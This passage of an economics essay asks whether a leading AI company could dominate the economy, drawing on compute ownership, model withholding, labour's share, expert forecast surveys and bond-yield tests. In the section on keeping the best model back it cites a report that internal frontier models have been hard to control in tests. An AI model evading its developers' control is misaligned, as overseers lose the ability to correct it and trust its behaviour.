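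Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, but only $70 billion is due in the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments for compute. These contracts could give Anthropic capacity that rivals can't get, but they commit a large part of its future income to other companies and would be ruinous if its growth stopped.

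### Who owns the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, the companies that develop the best models mostly don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

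Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer was using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, so DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. If so, even OpenAI was using less than about 15 per cent of the total.

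So no developer was close to the near-monopoly on compute that Davidson's company would need. To get one, the leading developer would have to outbid its competitors for chips that they often own. Google supplies computing capacity to Anthropic even though its Gemini models compete with Claude, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The chips' owners can raise their prices as a developer's profits grow, or refuse to renew its contract.

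The same arrangement could let the owners of data centres take much of the income. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to win because AI developers need more and more cloud computing. Cloud companies earn rent whichever model is ahead, including from businesses that run open-weight models. But at least three large cloud companies compete for that business, and their chip and power suppliers will want a share too.

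### Keeping the best model back

An operator could also keep its best system for its own use instead of selling it. Anthropic already decides who may use the full version of its strongest public model. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it said are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

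Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in tests. Some employees, citing safety, want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withheld a model would have the same advantage over its customers whether its motive was safety or power.

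An operator that withholds its best model could use it for AI research to lengthen its lead, or to compete with its own customers, as in Hanson's UberTool story. It could also supply the model selectively. Suppose ten insurers compete, and the operator offers the model to one of them in return for half its shares. If the model cuts that insurer's costs by 30 per cent, the insurer can undercut the other nine, and the operator ends up owning half of the company that dominates the industry. The operator would still own those shares after its technical lead had gone. But if the other nine could get an equally good system four months later, few of their customers would have had time to leave.

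An operator that withholds its AI from customers loses revenue. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With no sales and no spending cuts, that money would last about two years. Withholding would also free the compute that now serves customers. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, so giving up all its sales would only have doubled its research compute.

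Withholding only the newest model while still selling older ones would be much cheaper. The operator would lose the high price that a new ability can command at first. If that price falls by 66 per cent a quarter and the amount sold stays the same, about two thirds of all revenue from the ability comes in the first three months. In practice sales grow as prices fall, so a delay would cost less than that. Customers would also start to leave once a competitor released something better than the operator's old model. A company can therefore afford to withhold its best system for long only if its competitors are well behind or are withholding theirs too.

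Axios's report is better evidence of a gap between the AI companies and everyone else than of a lead by one company, since at least two have such models. If these companies kept their best systems to themselves for years, they could together gain control of some markets without any one of them dominating the others.

For now, denying a customer access to a released model would do limited damage in most kinds of work, because the customer could switch to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model a few months older. The damage would be much greater where the customer faces an opponent with the better system.

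### Arms races and busts

In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith expects arms races between users of AI to make the leading AI companies very rich. Banks, for example, have to defend their systems against attackers who use AI. Because a second-best model may not be good enough, each side has to buy the best one available, however expensive it is. Smith expects similar arms races in share trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising. In December 2025 he had wondered whether AI would be an important business with low profits, like airlines or solar power. He changed his emphasis when AI agents for programming began to earn a lot of money and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

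The open-weight lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity supports Smith's argument, since it gives attackers plenty of time to use a flaw that only newer models can find. An arms race makes customers willing to pay a high price, but two companies whose models are equally good at finding flaws can still undercut each other to win a bank's business. The group of leading companies has also changed since Smith wrote, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon moving closer to the top by October. Smith worries about a few giant companies whose owners hold most of the purchasing power, rather than a single winner, and he accepts that fast followers could still drive profits down.

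A crash could also concentrate the AI industry. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that the dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those in the railway industry, unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of American track went bankrupt. Financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the track.

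AI developers could be vulnerable in the same way, because they have promised to pay for compute years before they know whether customers will want it. If Anthropic stopped growing, it might have to sell itself or its contracts to a company with large profits from another business, such as Google or Amazon. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the owners of infrastructure could gain whether the boom continues or collapses, whereas earlier booms eventually spread their benefits widely. The paper describes open-weight models as a possible exception, since they would remain available to everyone after a crash.

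A bust could give the surviving companies control only slowly, however. It would happen because AI was earning less than investors expected, which is unlikely if AI is replacing most workers within a few years. The survivors would be buying data centres cheaply, but in an industry that was still a small part of the economy. Their position would be much stronger if AI capabilities jumped later, because fewer rivals would be left to copy the advance.

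### Labour's falling share

American employees' pay and benefits were a record low 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year in which their share is below half since records began in 1929.

AI companies can't have taken much of the income that workers no longer receive. One per cent of American income is about $320 billion a year, nearly five times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Workers' share was also well above 55 per cent in the early 1970s, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT. Some of the income workers no longer receive isn't anyone's profit, because gross income includes the cost of replacing equipment, and AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If a company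 spends $100 billion on chips that last five years, $20 billion of its gross income each year goes to replacing them.

Labour's share of national income could fall a long way without giving any AI operator control of the economy. Suppose it fell from 50 to 40 per cent because firms replaced staff with AI. If six AI suppliers competed, the firms might pay them a total of 1 per cent of national income and keep the other 9 per cent as higher profits, at least until competition forced the firms to cut their prices.

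An operator could also grow very rich without reducing labour's share, by taking income from other owners of capital. An AI company that replaced most office software would take its revenue largely from Microsoft and similar firms. This would raise the company's share of national profits but leave labour's share unchanged. American companies earn roughly $4 trillion a year before tax. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $2.6 billion, or a quarter of 1 per cent of what American companies earn in three months.

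## What experts and financial markets expect

Company accounts show only what AI has earned so far. To find out what people expect it to do next, researchers have asked specialists for forecasts, and economists have studied bond prices, which move when investors change their expectations of future growth.

### Whether progress will triple

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with very accurate records on other subjects. In the survey, published in August 2025, participants estimated how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029.

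The survey measured progress in effective compute, which counts both increases in computing power and more efficient methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Respondents estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

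The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When both groups assumed that AI already did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' rose only to 20.5 per cent.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Most experts thought even a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme effects.

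With so few respondents, one or two people could have changed either median. A threefold acceleration is also much smaller than the jump many writers on sudden takeovers imagine. For comparison, three years' progress in three months would be a twelvefold one.

### The same AI, different forecasts

A larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked about the economy directly. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists at companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed it, so the respondents may not be typical of their professions.

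All respondents forecast the American economy under the same three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms all paralegals and freelance programmers, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents judged for themselves how quickly firms would adopt AI. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance.

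The table shows median forecasts for the rapid scenario.

| | Recent level | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth, 2050 | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share, 2050 | 55% | 45% | 40% |

The two groups expect different rates of growth but the same concentration of wealth. An economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 5.3 per cent doubles in about 13. Both groups expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of wealth, a level last seen in the late 1930s, while superforecasters expect 75 per cent. But the richest tenth is more than 13 million households, so we can't tell from the forecast whether ownership would be concentrated in one company.

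Cunningham finds the growth forecasts hard to reconcile with the rapid-progress scenario, which describes something close to AGI by 2030 and 20 more years of progress after that. Economists expect this scenario to add only about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth compared with slow progress. Some people defend the low figure by saying that AGI could shrink the economy as well as expand it. Cunningham replies that economists' pessimistic forecasts should then be lower under rapid progress than in their overall forecast, but they are higher. For 2025–2029, the economists' pooled answers imply a 10 per cent chance of growth below 1.2 per cent under rapid progress, and the same chance of growth below 0.7 per cent in the overall forecast.

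The economists' main reason was slow adoption, and they compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, so the remaining tasks could still limit growth. Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They might therefore still disagree even if AI gets better.

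### What the economists signed

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

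ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of the four-sentence statement. According to the statement, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement says this could put many people out of work and also greatly raise living standards, so it calls on leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards helping people.

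The signatories warned about speed but gave no probability or date for the transformation. They did not warn that one company or state might take control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came closest in a separate comment, saying that leaving the matter to market forces risked "leaving most citizens behind".

People with very different expectations could sign the statement because it says "may" and "could". The Decoder lists Daron Acemoglu among the signatories, although his 2024 estimate of AI's effect on growth was one of the lowest. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

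### The test from interest rates

Investors risk their own money on the future, so prices may reflect their expectations. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops a test based on real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation.

Suppose a family spends $50,000 a year and expects to spend $500,000 a year in a decade. It has little reason to give up $1,000 now to have slightly more when it is rich. If most people expected such growth, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest rates. Expecting human extinction would have the same effect, because people would have less reason to save for years they don't expect to live through.

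In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + m,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and m is zero, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent.

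They also found some support in past data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But growth in those countries was never close to 30 per cent.

Real rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote their original post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

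Low interest rates are better evidence against near-certainty of drastic change from AI than against a modest chance of it. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that a payment in 30 years will be worthless to them, because they will be dead or too rich for it to matter. A bond that makes this payment should sell for 10 per cent less. Over 30 years, that discount raises the bond's annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points (−ln 0.9 / 30). A 50 per cent chance would raise it by 2.3 points.

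### What interest rates have done since

Long-term real interest rates roughly doubled between May 2023 and December 2026. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the 30-year real rate at 1.6 per cent in May 2023 and treated low rates as evidence that AGI was far off. On 3 December 2026, 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds yielded 3.31 per cent, according to *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) from the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

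A rise of 1.7 points would imply a 40 per cent chance of the outcome in that example if AI were the only cause, but there are others. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). Borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if savers expect no unusual growth.

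*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. They thought inflation and government deficits mattered more. If AI caused a fifth of the whole rise since 2023, that would imply about a 10 per cent chance in the same example. This is a rough illustration, because ING was explaining a rise over a shorter period and in yields that include inflation.

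Short-term real rates are high as well. Two-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.81 per cent on the same day, only half a percentage point less than 30-year ones. Investors were certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). If investors confidently expected explosive growth in the 2030s, long-term bonds would yield far more than short-term ones. The 10-year and 30-year yields together imply a real rate of only about 3.5 per cent from 2036 to 2056.

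### Yields fall when new models come out

If the test works, good news about AI should raise long-term rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

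The simple theory implies that investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth or a lower chance of some extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that other theories fit the same data. For example, good news about AI might make the government's finances look safer, or enrich wealthy people who save most of their gains.

In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds then expect to be poorer, so they save more even though the economy is booming.

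The test is therefore least reliable when a few owners keep the gains, the outcome that people worried about economic control fear most. If one operator took nearly all the income from AI and everyone else expected to lose their jobs, most people would want to save as much as they could, and low interest rates would reflect their fear of losing work.

Andrews and Farboodi mention a result by Björkegren (2026) that may fit this explanation. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Investors may expect open-weight models to spread the gains more widely, but the difference could have other causes and is not direct evidence of what investors think about monopoly.

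Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of the same ones. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods might not. For example, someone who expects AI to find a treatment for ageing in 2040 has a good reason to save for it.

### What share prices can show

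High share prices for AI companies are easier to explain than bond yields, but they say little about control. A simple formula for a company's value is

value = next year's profit / (required return − growth of profit).

If investors require a return of 7 per cent and expect profits to grow by 4 per cent a year, a company worth $5 trillion needs to earn only $150 billion next year, or about 0.5 per cent of American output. A company that earned half of American output as profit would be worth more than $500 trillion on the same assumptions.

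Investors might be paying for a small chance of owning an enormous company. A 1 per cent chance of owning one worth $500 trillion is worth $5 trillion, the same as a much more certain $150 billion a year. We can't infer from the share price which of the two they expect. They would also pay less for the $500 trillion company if they expected a government to tax or nationalise it.

Faster growth can lower share prices. Chow and colleagues point out that it raises the return investors require, and this may outweigh the effect of higher profits. If the required return in the example rises from 7 to 9 per cent and profits stay the same, the company's value falls from $5 trillion to $3 trillion.

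The companies' own investment is better evidence of high hopes. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending on AI. But all five are spending heavily at once, and at most one of them could gain control of the economy.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early forecasts of AI ability were far too optimistic. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can, and the mathematician I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000.

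Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for software tasks also proved too low well before the year ended.

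AI researchers have changed their long-range forecasts considerably. Chow and colleagues cite a survey published in 2018, in which the median date for AI to outperform people at every task was 2061, and one published in 2022, in which it was 2059. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median was 2047. Because the median moved by 12 years between the last two surveys, the exact date deserves little weight.

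The 2025 forecasts of a threefold acceleration have not yet been resolved. METR estimated in October 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, which makes the superforecasters' forecast of 8 per cent look low. But the forecast question was about effective compute over two full years, so METR's estimate doesn't settle it.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have more often been too high than too low. The mass automation predicted in the 2010s did not arrive on time, and radiologists, who were expected to be replaced, kept their jobs. It is too early to judge Dario Amodei's 2025 suggestion that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent by 2030.

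Bond markets have been wrong about growth too. In January 2000, during the internet boom, ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds yielded more than 4 per cent, well above today's rate. Over the next ten years the American economy grew by less than 2 per cent a year.

This record supports economists who expect AI to improve faster than the economy changes. But it comes from technologies that could do only some of the work people do, so it is weaker evidence about the rapid scenario, in which AI can do most of that work.
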